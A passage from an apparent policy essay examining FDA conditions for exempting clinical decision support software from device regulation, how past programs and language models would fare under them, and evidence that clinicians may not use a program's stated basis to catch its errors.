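- It supports or makes recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the program.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the program's purpose, its inputs, the data behind it, its general method and its validation results. It also recommends that the program flag missing or unexpected patient information. These recommendations also cover proprietary software, and a summary of the AI techniques is enough to describe the method. A company therefore doesn't have to use a readable model or publish its weights. The FDA also doesn't ask for a test of whether the program's stated reasons are the ones that produced its output.

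The conditions would divide the programs described earlier in unexpected ways. MYCIN could show its rules but might still be regulated, because it advised on meningitis and the FDA holds that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for urgent decisions. A program like Babylon's would be a device because it advises patients. QMR might be exempt, since the FDA's examples of software it does not intend to regulate as a device include a program that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values. A language model that gives doctors a similar list of diagnoses might also be exempt.

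The fourth condition is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for bad advice will be less likely to follow it. Jabbour and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, although their program would be a device under the rule because it analysed X-rays. The FDA recognises that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions and advises developers not to overload users with information. But it suggests only that developers may need to test usability in some cases.

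Clinicians also need good judgment to correct a program. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions (47.1 per cent). The researchers had chosen difficult cases, but doctors most want help with those. A doctor who reviews the basis for good advice in such a case could still reject it and choose something worse, as the Kenyan clinical officers often did.

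A developer could measure how often clinicians accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones by showing them a mixture of both, with the basis for each. The FDA's recommendations do not require such a test, so a program can qualify for the exemption without evidence that clinicians can use the stated basis to catch its mistakes.
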